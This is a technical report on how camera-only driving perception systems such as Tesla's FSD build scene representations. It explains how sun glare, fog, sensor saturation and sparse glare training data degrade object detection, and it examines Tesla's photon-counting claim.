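# Camera-Only Perception for Driving: Sun Glare, Object Permanence and Unstable Scene Representations

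## How a camera-only system turns images into a driving plan

Camera-only perception means estimating a vehicle's surroundings with cameras but no radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Tesla is its best-known user. In an update to shareholders, Tesla (2025) called its approach "a camera-only architecture with neural networks", trained on data from millions of its own cars. The company sells the resulting software as Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. Tesla's cars also had radar until the company began phasing it out in 2021. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, and Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving chips and software, still combine cameras with radar and lidar.

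Cameras are cheap, and they capture the colour of a traffic light and the words on a sign. They do not measure distance, and much of the processing described below compensates for that.

### From pixels to a map of the road

A frame is one set of simultaneous images from all the cameras. On a Tesla, a frame contains seven or eight five-megapixel images, according to the 2025 conference talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team. Suppose one frame shows a pedestrian on the kerb 40 metres ahead, walking towards a parked van.

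A neural network first converts each image into features, which are grids of numbers that encode edges and textures and, in deeper layers, patterns typical of a leg or a wheel. The network learns what to encode during training. The features are still tied to positions in an image, but the planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, needs positions on the road in metres. The next step therefore moves the features into a shared space around the car. There are three common formats for the result, and some systems use more than one.

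A bird's-eye-view map is a top-down grid of the ground in which every square holds learned features. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang et al., 2026) traces the standard way of building this map to a few earlier methods, including Lift-Splat-Shoot and BEVFormer. For each image position, Lift-Splat-Shoot estimates the probability of each of a range of distances, then places the features along the line of sight in proportion to those probabilities. If the estimate for a pedestrian is split between 38 and 43 metres, her features are spread over several squares along that line. BEVFormer instead starts with a square of ground, computes where it would appear in each camera, and gathers features from there.

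An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and marks each one as filled or free, often with a label such as "vehicle" or "vegetation". Because the grid is three-dimensional, it can represent a fallen branch or an overhanging load that fits no familiar category. The drawback is its size, since a grid of 40-centimetre cells covering 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres has 640,000 of them. The paper *SDGOCC* (2025) credits Tesla's perception system with inspiring much of the academic work on camera-based occupancy, and lists one method, VoxFormer, that fills in a complete labelled volume from flat images alone.

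An object query is a list of numbers that represents one possible object. The network starts with several hundred queries and repeatedly updates each one using the image features. Each query ends up either describing an object's position, size and heading or with a score near zero. This is much more compact than a grid because most of the space around a car is empty.

### Why direction is easy and distance is not

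A lens sends all the light that arrives from one direction to one place on the sensor. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead lands at the horizontal image position

x = f · X / Z,

where f is the focal length measured in pixels. Double both X and Z, and x stays the same. A pixel therefore fixes a line running out from the lens, and the object may sit anywhere along that line. A car at 60 metres and a half-size model of it at 30 metres make the same picture.

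To choose a point on the line of sight, the network needs outside knowledge, much of which comes from the sizes of familiar objects. An object W metres wide that covers w pixels must be at distance Z = f · W / w, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 30 pixels at 60 metres. If the network measures 29 pixels, it estimates 62 metres. At 20 metres the same car covers 90 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by only about 20 centimetres. For a given pixel error, the distance error grows with the square of the distance. If the network instead assumes the car is ten per cent wider than it is, it overestimates the distance by ten per cent at any range.

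Other cues also help the system estimate distance. On a flat road, the height in the image at which tyres meet tarmac gives distance, and successive frames from a moving car work somewhat like two eyes set apart. Motion between frames helps least straight ahead, because an object in the car's path hardly changes direction as the car approaches. Elluswamy made a related point about reconstructing scenes from Tesla video, noting that cars mostly drive forward in a line, so the viewpoints offer little baseline, the separation that triangulation depends on. Networks learn all these cues from examples and use them well in good conditions, but the distance they produce is still an inference.

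Lidar and radar measure distance. Lidar emits a laser pulse and times the echo; a return after 400 nanoseconds means an object is 60 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures relative speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says lidar has millimetre precision, though makers of automotive units more often specify a few centimetres. It also says radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust.

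### Detections, thresholds and mAP

The network gives each object it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections but is not necessarily a probability, so the share of detections scored 0.6 that are real may not be 60%. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every detection below it. A false positive is a detection that matches no real object, and a false negative is a real object with no detection left after this step.

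In a frame with four pedestrians, a network might produce five detections, scored 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15. The 0.60 detection is a post, the 0.15 detection is a shadow, and the network misses the fourth pedestrian. After low-scoring detections are discarded, precision is the share of the remaining detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found.

| Threshold | Detections kept | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
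|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Every threshold produces some errors, because a high one makes the system miss people and a low one makes the car brake for shadows. Average precision avoids choosing a single threshold by measuring precision and recall at all of them and taking the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.69 here. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this value over all object classes.

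The score also depends on what counts as a match. nuScenes is a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each about 20 seconds long and filmed with six cameras. Its benchmark counts a detection as a match if its centre lies within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. If the network places a pedestrian at 43 metres instead of 40, the detection matches only at the 4-metre tolerance.

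mAP has two limits that matter for the rest of this report. It combines results across all confidence thresholds, while a car has to run with particular ones. It also scores each frame separately, so a detector that always misses the same tenth of pedestrians can score the same as one that misses a different tenth every frame. On the road, the first would never detect some people, and the second would detect everyone only intermittently.

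### Tracks, predictions and the plan

A tracker links detections across frames into a track, a record that the pedestrian in this frame is the same one as a moment ago. Tracks provide information that no single image can, such as her speed. In query-based systems, the slot itself can pass from one frame to the next, which makes tracking and detection nearly one operation. A prediction stage then extends each track a few seconds ahead, usually as several possible paths, each with a probability. The pedestrian might stop at the kerb, or she might step out past the van. The planner picks a path and speed that stay safe across the likely futures. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car covers those 40 metres in just under three seconds, and the whole chain has to run many times in that time.

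How much of this the planner receives depends on the design. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, divides a modular system into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers build each module separately, and the planner works from a list of objects. When something goes wrong, they can check whether the pedestrian was on the list. The list is also the design's weakness. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without context. An entry such as "person, 40 metres, walking" doesn't show that she is looking at her phone. The list also leaves out anyone who scores below the detection threshold, such as a person who scores 0.28 when the threshold is 0.3.

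An end-to-end system trains every stage from images to planned path together, as one network or several connected ones. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust the weights at every earlier stage. The planner may use learned features instead of a list of detected objects, so weak evidence can still influence the plan. An early example, ALVINN, steered a vehicle in 1989 with a small network that took in a camera image and laser range data. Engineers find it harder to trace a bad decision to its cause in an end-to-end system, so they often add auxiliary heads, parts of the network that turn internal features into readable boxes or lane lines.

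The label "end-to-end" can mislead, however. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says it describes how a system is trained and leaves the layout open. A system trained end to end can still represent objects explicitly, as SparseDrive, the driving network that Papais and colleagues extended, does with its queries.

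### What Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye describe

Elluswamy said in 2025 that Tesla had switched to a single large network that turns pixels and other sensor data into the next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. He mainly argued that engineers cannot easily write human preferences into code, such as how early and how hard to brake for an obstacle. He added that separating perception from planning can lose critical information and makes it hard to pass uncertainty from one to the other. He gave the same account in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), where he listed the inputs as camera video, maps, navigation, the car's own motion and audio. "Camera-only" therefore describes how the car perceives its surroundings, not everything the network receives. The network can also output detected vehicles, traffic lights and road boundaries, which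 Tesla uses for debugging.

Tesla's undated web page *AI & Robotics* gives a somewhat different account. It describes 48 networks, some of which estimate depth from single cameras while others build bird's-eye views. The talks are the better guide to current cars because the page fits an older design, but Tesla has published little that would let outsiders check. The account may also soon be out of date. In EVwire's *Tesla TSLA Q1 2026 earnings call full transcript* (2026), the company promises a "complete overhaul of the software architecture" in version 15, due by early 2027.

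Waymo's design falls between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs both explicit objects and learned features. A second, built with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle by the road. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and propose paths, and a separate validation layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo trains the whole model end to end.

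Mobileye stays closest to the modular pattern. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, which the company's engineers develop independently, along with some end-to-end learning. In remarks on its fourth-quarter 2025 results, Mobileye said it trains its planner in simulation by self-play because planning takes far more examples to learn than perception does.

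### With a driver and without one

The consequences of missing a pedestrian depend partly on whether a human is supervising the car. In supervised driver assistance, which the industry calls Level 2 and which includes FSD in customers' cars, the software drives and a human remains responsible. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions and notes that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous". In driverless operation, usually Level 4, nobody in the car is responsible for monitoring the driving. Waymo runs its service this way. By July 2026, Tesla ran unsupervised robotaxis in six cities in Texas and Florida, while its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver.

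When a driver supervises the system, a crash happens only if the system misses the object and the driver fails to step in. These failures are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities understates the risk. A low sun that washes out the camera image is also in the driver's eyes, and months of smooth driving dull attention. A similar problem appeared in the crashes behind *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, in which FSD gave no warning that its cameras had deteriorated until immediately before impact.

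Without a human supervisor, only the car's own systems can catch a missed detection. Waymo has lidar, radar and a validation layer. Tesla runs copies of its networks on two chips that cross-check each other, which protects against a broken chip. But two copies of the same network will tend to make the same mistake when given the same washed-out images.

### Three ways to lose a pedestrian

If the sun is low behind the pedestrian and drives the pixels around her to their maximum value, no network, however large, can recover her from that frame, because the information is not in it. An earlier frame or another camera may still show her.

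Even without sun glare, the network's distance estimate for a pedestrian in plain view can be unstable, changing from 40 metres to 43 and then 38 in successive frames. At 30 frames a second, a three-metre jump between frames would imply a speed of 90 metres a second, so the tracker has to smooth the estimates. Smoothing delays its response when the pedestrian starts to run.

When a pedestrian walks behind a van, the software stops receiving detections of her and may eventually delete her track, even if the cameras are working and every earlier estimate was good. If it does, the planner treats the space behind the van as empty until she steps out. Papais and colleagues illustrate this failure with a pedestrian near a crossing, whom SparseDrive drops once something blocks the view.

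More training data can make an unstable estimate steadier, but it cannot restore light that the sensor never recorded. Neither more data nor the missing light would help a system that keeps no record of people it can no longer see. Crash reports seldom separate these three problems. NHTSA writes that in each of a group of poor-visibility crashes, FSD "lost track of or never detected" a vehicle ahead. "Never detected" suggests missing information, while "lost track" could describe any of the three.

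## What sun glare, fog and dust do to a camera image

A low sun in the front camera's field of view turns the image pale. Faults in the glass, the sensor or the image-processing software can all produce this paleness, and each leaves a different amount of information for the network to use. Fog and dust have a similar effect in the air, before the light reaches the car.

### From light to numbers

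Light from the road passes through the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the camera's sensor. Dust, scratches and the edges of the lens opening send a small share of it to the wrong place on the sensor. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a simulation of cameras in driving scenes, models this by spreading each point of the scene into a pattern and adding the patterns together. The stray light from a parked van is too faint to matter, but the stray light from the sun can be brighter than the image of the road.

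The sensor's pixels then turn light into electric charge. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting cameras from lasers, gives figures for one sensor. About 56% of the photons (particles of light) that reach a pixel free an electron, and the pixel collects these electrons until the exposure ends. It can hold up to 25,500 electrons, its full-well capacity. Once full, the pixel is saturated, and more light does not change its output.

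At the end of the exposure, the sensor reads out the charge. Reading adds a random error, the read noise, of about 10 electrons in this sensor. An amplifier then multiplies the result by a gain, and a converter rounds it to a whole number. These numbers are the raw sensor data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging*, write a raw reading as

I = min(Φ · Δt / g + I₀ + e, I_max),

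where Φ is the light falling on the pixel, Δt is the exposure time, g is a gain constant, I₀ is a fixed offset, e is noise, and I_max is the highest value the sensor can record. Because of the "min", the ceiling applies before the data leave the sensor.

An image signal processor (ISP) usually turns the raw data into a picture for people to view. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the ISP estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. It also reduces noise, balances the colours and applies a tone curve. The curve maps the readings to the 256 levels per colour of an 8-bit picture, so many different raw readings end up at the same level.

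Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect sensor would produce a noisy image. A pixel that collects N electrons on average varies from frame to frame by about the square root of N, so one that collects 10,000 varies by about 100. This noise matters a great deal in glare.

### Dynamic range and bit depth

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light levels a sensor can record in one frame. Engineers express it in decibels (dB):

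dynamic range = 20 · log₁₀(brightest / darkest).

Twenty decibels is a ratio of ten to one, 60 is a thousand to one, and 120 is a million to one. The brightest level a sensor can record is its full well, and the darkest is usually its read noise, since a weaker signal disappears in it. The sensor that Peng and colleagues model has a full well of 25,500 and a read noise of 10.5, a ratio of about 2,400, or 68 dB.

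Driving scenes often exceed that. According to Liu, Shah and Wandell, a headlamp at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark verge beside it, a range of 100 dB. The sun's disc is on the order of a million times as bright as the road below it. A camera needs to record the road in the same frame as the sun, but it doesn't need detail on the sun's surface.

Bit depth is the number of binary digits in each reading, which sets how many steps the converter can distinguish. It differs from dynamic range, though people often confuse the two. The same sensor's 16-bit readings can run up to 65,535, a scale that would span 96 dB, but at its gain of 0.37 counts per electron, a full pixel reads only about 9,400. The top six-sevenths of the scale is unused, and a converter with more bits would not record any brighter light. With too few bits, coarse steps merge different pixel signals into the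 same reading. To cover 120 dB in equal steps, a sensor needs 20 bits as well as pixels that can handle that range.

### Saturation, veiling glare and lens flare

Veiling glare is stray light spread across the whole image. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from lens flare, which consists of streaks, spots and ghost images that typically appear when a bright source is in or near the field of view.

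Even a little scattering can produce a strong veil. Suppose the sun's disc is a million times as bright as the road and fills 1/15,000 of the picture. If the windscreen and lens scatter 1% of its light evenly over the picture, every pixel gains about two-thirds of the road's brightness. A greasy windscreen that scatters 6% adds four times the road's brightness. In practice the veil is thickest near the sun, which is often where the road ahead is.

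Lens flare is more local. Liu, Shah and Wandell attribute its streaks to light scattering at the edge of the lens opening and on dust and scratches. Ghosts come from reflections between lens surfaces. A modern coated surface reflects less than 1% of the light, and light must reflect at least twice to form a ghost on the sensor, so each pair of surfaces sends less than a ten-thousandth of the source's light into a ghost. The sun is bright enough that its ghosts can still be visible. Flare has edges, so it can cover an object or resemble one, whereas a smooth veil makes everything fainter.

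This example uses illustrative numbers to compare a veil with saturation. In a clear frame, a pixel showing the road collects 2,000 electrons and one showing a dark car collects 1,000. Contrast is the difference between the two readings divided by the road reading. Signal-to-noise is the same difference divided by the square root of the road reading, which is roughly the photon noise. A veil then adds 8,000 electrons to both pixels.

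| Situation | Road | Car | Contrast | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 22 |
| Veil of 8,000 electrons | 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Same veil, pixel fills at 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Same veil, exposure cut to a quarter | 2,500 | 2,250 | 0.1 | 5 |

The veil cuts the contrast to a fifth but only about halves the signal-to-noise ratio. The car looks almost invisible to a person, but it is still clearly distinct from the road in the data. A car 60 metres away might cover 750 pixels, and averaging over them reduces the random noise by a factor of about 27. If the pixels saturate at 9,000 electrons, averaging doesn't help, because all 750 hold the same value as the road.

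Software can subtract a veil of known thickness. Subtracting 8,000 electrons from both readings restores the contrast to 0.5, but the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 10 because the random variation in those electrons remains. Finding the right amount to subtract is also hard. Qian and colleagues describe a veiled image as the clean image multiplied by a transmission factor, plus added glare, with both varying across the picture. Each pixel gives the software one reading per colour but several unknowns, so a grey patch could be a pale object under a thin veil or a dark one under a thick veil. They train a network on examples to estimate the transmission and the glare, so its output is a well-informed guess.

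A shorter exposure directly prevents saturation, as the last row of the table shows. It halves the signal-to-noise ratio again, but the car remains visible in the image. The camera has to set the exposure before it takes the frame.

### Exposure control and its lag

The camera sets each exposure using what it recorded earlier. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Depth-guided Multi-view Exposure Bracketing for HDR Robot Vision*, use a simple rule of this kind:

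new exposure = old exposure × (target mean brightness / measured mean brightness),

within the limits of the hardware. Brightness here runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is saturation. The rule works well when the light changes slowly, but a tunnel exit exposes its weakness.

Suppose the scene outside is 1,000 times as bright as the tunnel and the target mean is 0.2. With the tunnel's exposure, the first frame outside would have a mean of 200, but saturation caps it at 1, so the rule shortens the exposure by a factor of five instead of 1,000. The next three frames also saturate, and the fifth is usable though slightly too bright. At 30 frames a second, the four lost frames last 0.13 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels nearly four metres. The real gap may be shorter, because the exit of a real tunnel grows gradually in the picture and a better rule can react faster.

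The same rule handles entering a tunnel more easily. The first frame is too dark, but the sensor can still measure its mean brightness, so one step can correct most of the error, up to the longest exposure that the frame rate allows. Exposure lag in either direction ends after a few frames, while glare from a low sun lasts as long as the car faces it.

Which part of the image the camera measures to set its exposure also matters. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019) simulated about 5,000 city scenes and tested how far away a network could detect cars. In bright scenes, average precision fell to 0.5 at about 140 metres with the best of three exposures, at 125 metres with one a hundred times longer, and at 100 metres with one ten times shorter. In dim scenes, that distance was about 130 metres with the best exposure, and a wrong choice cut it to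 35 metres or less. In informal trials, setting the exposure from the whole image often left cars in shadow too dark, because the exposure was kept short to avoid saturating the bright sky. Measuring a small central region worked better. On a road that runs towards a setting sun, though, the centre may be the brightest part of the image.

Sometimes no single exposure works. Liu, Shah and Wandell photographed a night scene with a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and reproduced the series in simulation. Longer exposures at first made a cyclist and a motorcyclist easier to see, but at the longest, flare from headlights behind them had spread enough to mask a significant part of both.

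### Sensors with a higher dynamic range

Carmakers can buy sensors that take several exposures at once. One design, the split pixel, has a large and a small light detector in each pixel. Liu, Shah and Wandell simulated an Omnivision version in which the small detector is 100 times less sensitive. The sensor reads the large detector twice, with high and low gain, and the small one once, then combines the three readings. If both detectors could hold the same charge, the small one would saturate at 100 times the brightness, which adds 40 dB of dynamic range.

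In a simulated tunnel, the large detector saturated across the bright opening, while the combined image kept contrast both there and on the dark walls. In a night scene, headlight flare saturated wide areas of the large detector's image. The small detector kept some contrast in those areas, which made a motorcyclist easier to see. The combined image also still showed a deer in the dark.

The extra range lowers the signal-to-noise ratio in the bright part of a scene. In the figures from Peng and colleagues, the large detector is full at 25,500 electrons, where photon noise is about 160 electrons, so the signal is 160 times the noise. At the same brightness the small detector holds only about 255 electrons. Its photon noise and read noise together are about 19 electrons, so its signal is only 13 times the noise. A 10% contrast there changes the signal by 25 electrons, barely more than the noise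 in one pixel. Two sensors with the same dynamic range can therefore differ widely in how well they record faint contrast in bright areas.

Exposure bracketing, which takes long and short exposures in turn, avoids that penalty but introduces ghosting, because objects move between exposures. A car crossing the road at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 17 centimetres in 12 milliseconds, or around eight pixels at a distance of 20 metres with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Tao and colleagues devote much of their review to the many methods for removing such ghosts. Kim and colleagues instead give each of several cameras a different exposure and merge the simultaneous images. A bright lamp stayed saturated with three cameras, but its details appeared with eight. They align the images using depth from lidar or an active stereo sensor, neither of which a camera-only car has. Aligning the images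 by matching them alone gave worse results.

These techniques have greatly widened the range of brightness a sensor can record. An older automotive sensor, the MT9V024, which the 2019 simulations copied and which Mobileye systems have used, has a linear range of 55 dB, or about 560 to one. Manufacturers now advertise automotive sensors with 120 to 150 dB. These figures come from combined readings, so they are a poor guide to noise at any one brightness. None of these sensors removes a veil that formed in the glass, but a wide-range sensor records the veil and the car together without clipping, so later software can try to separate them.

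### Fog and dust

Fog also adds a veil and weakens the light from the scene, but it does so in the air, and its effect grows with distance. Water droplets scatter some of an object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. An object at distance d appears with brightness

L(d) = L₀ · exp(−βd) + A · (1 − exp(−βd)),

where L₀ is its brightness up close, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and β measures how much light the air scatters or absorbs per metre. For an object against the horizon sky, whose brightness is A, this reduces to Koschmieder's law:

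contrast = initial contrast × exp(−βd).

Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5% of its original value. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the extinction coefficient β is about 3 divided by the visibility distance. When visibility is 200 metres, β is 0.015 per metre, and contrast at 100 metres is about 22% of its original value, since exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

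| Visibility | Contrast left at 40 m | At 100 m | At 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 89% | 74% | 55% |
| 200 m | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 9% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

A car seen against dark tarmac loses contrast faster than the law suggests, because fog brightens the tarmac too. If the road and car from the glare example are 100 metres away in 200-metre visibility, and the fog's own brightness corresponds to 4,000 electrons, the camera records about 3,550 electrons for the road and about 3,330 for the car. Contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.06, and the signal-to-noise ratio from 22 to just under 4.

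The image is poor, but the car is still in the data because it covers a few hundred pixels. A camera with low noise could in principle pick out an object whose contrast is below the 5% threshold for human sight. But contrast falls exponentially with distance, so a detector that needs only a tenth as much contrast, 0.5% instead of 5%, can detect objects only about 1.8 times as far away. Beyond that, each extra metre removes signal faster than better processing can recover it.

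Dust absorbs light as well as scattering it. It arrives in gusts or behind another vehicle, so β can change within seconds and across the image. Koschmieder's law assumes uniform air, so it is only a rough guide in such conditions.

Fog and glare can look alike, but software cannot treat them the same way. Fog veils distant objects more than near ones, so an algorithm that estimates distance can also estimate how much of the veil to subtract. Glare from the windscreen covers near and far objects alike, which is why Qian and colleagues argue that methods designed to remove haze don't suit veiling glare.

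### Tesla's photon-counting claim

On Tesla's Q1 2025 earnings call, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked about sun glare, fog and dust, which he understood to blind the company's cameras (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that glare "does not blind the camera". He said Tesla uses "direct photon count", which takes the sensor's readings and bypasses the image signal processor (ISP), whose processing washes out the picture and adds noise. According to Musk, this lets a car "drive pretty much straight at the sun" and see in fog slightly better than the average person. He did not mention dust.

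Basenor's *How Tesla FSD Sees Through Extreme Glare Better Than You Can*, a blog post from a seller of Tesla accessories, traces the claim to November 2021, before that call. On 9 May 2026 Musk posted two images of the same scene, one washed out and one clear. He labelled the first "human-perceived RGB" and the second a "photon count reconstruction", according to the technology site KOCPC. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) reports that cars and lane markings are visible in the clear version. Tesla posted video clips on the same theme in May and September, captioning the later one "Photon count reconstruction FTW", according to Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points* (2026).

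The term "photon counting" is imprecise. Some specialised sensors register individual photons, but an ordinary camera pixel accumulates charge, and its raw reading is roughly proportional to the light it received, plus noise. Musk's description matches an ordinary sensor whose raw readings are the network's input.

Raw data retains whatever the ISP discards. In the example, the veiled road and car measure 10,000 and 9,000 electrons, both below the 25,500 at which the sensor fills. If the ISP maps everything above 8,000 electrons to white, the two look identical in the picture but still differ by 1,000 electrons in the raw data, and a network trained on raw data can use that difference. In this case Musk is right that the processing washed out the image, and his pair of images may well show this.

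Raw data cannot help once a pixel has saturated, because the pixel's value is the same before and after the ISP. Tao and colleagues' formula for signal-to-noise drops to zero at that point. In the split-pixel simulations, for example, the large detector had already saturated at the tunnel opening, and the improvement there came from adding a less sensitive detector. Whether Tesla's cameras saturate when facing the sun depends on their dynamic range and exposure times, and on how much light the windscreen scatters. The saturated area might be a small patch around the sun with a short exposure and clean glass, but a long exposure or a dirty windscreen could spread it across the lane ahead.

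Scattered light also reaches the pixels before any processing, so bypassing the ISP leaves the veil and its noise in place. The first Basenor post attributes glare to the ISP's compression and omits this scattering. Dirt on the glass is worse, since it blocks light from the scene and scatters sunlight. InsideEVs' *All This Just For a Waymo To Drive Better* reports that low sun can wash out images from Tesla's forward cameras, especially on cars with the older Hardware 3 computer, and that smudges, windscreen glare and morning dew can worsen the effect.

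Tesla has also worked on the optics. A post in the Motley Fool forum thread *Risk of Tesla camera-only self-driving* describes a Tesla patent application for a glare shield with a microscopic cone texture and motors to position it. The shield is meant to reduce stray light in the optics, which raw data cannot fix, though Tesla may never build it.

Musk's two images are weaker evidence than they look, because a network that reconstructs a picture can fill a saturated patch with plausible content. Tao and colleagues describe recent methods that do so deliberately. A sharp car in the output could therefore have been recorded by the camera or filled in by the network. The raw readings or a simultaneous record from another sensor would settle which. Useful public tests would feed the same scenes to two networks, one trained on raw data and one on processed pictures, and report results separately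 for saturated and unsaturated areas.

Tesla has shown the US regulator more than it has shown the public. It gave NHTSA a presentation on direct photon counting on 22 July 2025 and, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), asked the agency to withhold the marked material, which included data captured in poor visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the feature or which cars had it. The agency asked for further details in July 2026 in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

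Without those dates, the crash record cannot settle the argument. The investigation covers a fatal crash on 28 November 2023, two years after the date Basenor gives for Musk's first public description of the method. That crash is evidence about the method only if the car was already using raw data, in which case the method did not prevent a crash in reduced visibility.

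## How glare and low contrast affect object detection

Glare can cut a car's contrast in a camera image to a fifth of its usual level. The detector may then miss the car even though the camera recorded it, because the network learned what cars look like mostly from clear images. Low contrast can also lower the car's confidence score or shift its estimated position, and the network can mistake flare for an object.

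### From a weak signal to a wrong detection

The first layers of a detector respond to differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. In the earlier glare example, the veil leaves the difference between road and car unchanged. Exposure control or image processing then shrinks that difference to a fifth as it brings the picture back to normal brightness, so the car's edges produce a correspondingly weaker response.

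Later layers add up the evidence for each possible object in a single number, z. Most detectors turn it into a confidence score with the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Most places in an image contain no object, so training pushes z well below zero wherever evidence is lacking. Suppose z is −3 with no evidence, and a clearly visible car adds 6. The car then scores 0.95. With half the evidence it scores 0.5, and with a fifth it scores 0.14, so a threshold of 0.3 would discard it. Real networks are less linear, but they tend to give similar outputs for a barely visible car and an empty road.

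Detecting an object too late can be as bad as missing it. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 48 kilometres an hour. They averaged the scores of five public detectors and required the average to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres away, its comfortable stopping distance on dry asphalt. Their formula gives about 51 metres on wet asphalt, so bad weather can double the distance at which the sign must be detected while also making it harder to see. Fog and a low sun hurt detection most. But in the first set of 972 scenarios, the "low sun" was 10 degrees below the horizon, so it tested the effect of darkness rather than glare.

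Low contrast also shifts the estimated positions of objects. If a veil hides the pale edge of a car that covers 30 pixels at 60 metres, and the network measures 27 pixels, it places the car at 67 metres. *RoboBEV* (2023) measured the effect of low contrast by digitally altering nuScenes images. For one camera-based detector, mAP fell from 0.43 on clean images to 0.30 on over-bright ones and 0.29 in artificial fog, while average position error rose only from 0.58 to 0.65 metres. This understates the shift in position, because nuScenes computes the error only for detections within two metres of a real object and counts larger shifts as misses, which lower the mAP instead. The error in estimated speed rose more sharply on the over-bright images, from 0.24 to 0.38 metres a second.

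Flare can also make a detector report objects that do not exist. In examples from *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General Purpose Pipeline* (2023), a standard detector reported one patch of flare as a car and another as a traffic light, and missed a motorcycle behind a streak of flare. *FlareX* (2025) shows bicycles that a detector misses or labels as motorcycles because of flare. Both papers show selected images, so they establish that these errors occur but not how often.

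### Bright sky and grey fog

A detector that misses a white lorry against a bright sky fails for a different reason than one that misses a grey car in fog. If the side of the lorry and the sky behind it both saturate the camera's pixels, the image doesn't record the outline between them. Driving closer or training the detector further won't recover that outline, although the lorry's wheels and the shadow underneath may still be visible. A shorter exposure or a sensor with a higher dynamic range could preserve the outline.

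A dark car against the same sky has a sharp outline, but an exposure short enough to keep detail in the sky leaves the car almost black. The network then gets only a silhouette, without windows, lights or colour.

Fog can hide a car without saturating any pixels. A grey car differs from the fog behind it by a few per cent, which is close to the noise, so changing the exposure hardly helps. Contrast increases as the car gets closer, so the network usually detects it late, though more training on faint objects could lead to earlier detection. Colour also matters, since a red car would stand out at the same distance. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the causes of such failures into the observer, the environment and the target, and a grey car in fog involves at least the last two.

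### Why glare is scarce in training data

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 40 hours and 25 minutes of dashcam video, mostly around Orlando, Florida, to build *GLARE*, a dataset of traffic signs in sun glare. Only 18 minutes, less than 1%, showed glare and a sign together. The share of video with any glare was higher, but still small for a sunny place.

Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error over all examples. If one example in 130 contains glare, a network can fail on every glare example and barely worsen the average. Researchers also have trouble finding such examples, because few datasets label them. The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that several widely used driving datasets include night and rain, while fewer record fog or glare. Glare examples from one camera also may not suit another. *Robust Glare Detection* (Abolfazli Esfahani,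 2021) points out that the look of glare depends on the camera's shutter speed and exposure.

Glare also affects the labels, because annotators can mark only what they can see in the image. An object hidden by glare usually gets no label, so a detector is not penalized for missing it in testing and learns in training to treat that part of the image as background.

Gray and colleagues tested how training on glare images affects sign detection in glare. They trained seven detectors on LISA (an older American sign dataset without glare), on their own glare images, or on both, and tested them all in glare. Average mAP was 0.19 with LISA alone, 0.40 with the glare images alone, and 0.45 with both according to their results table, although their text gives 0.42. Scores also varied by detector, ranging from 0.10 to 0.31 among those trained on LISA alone.

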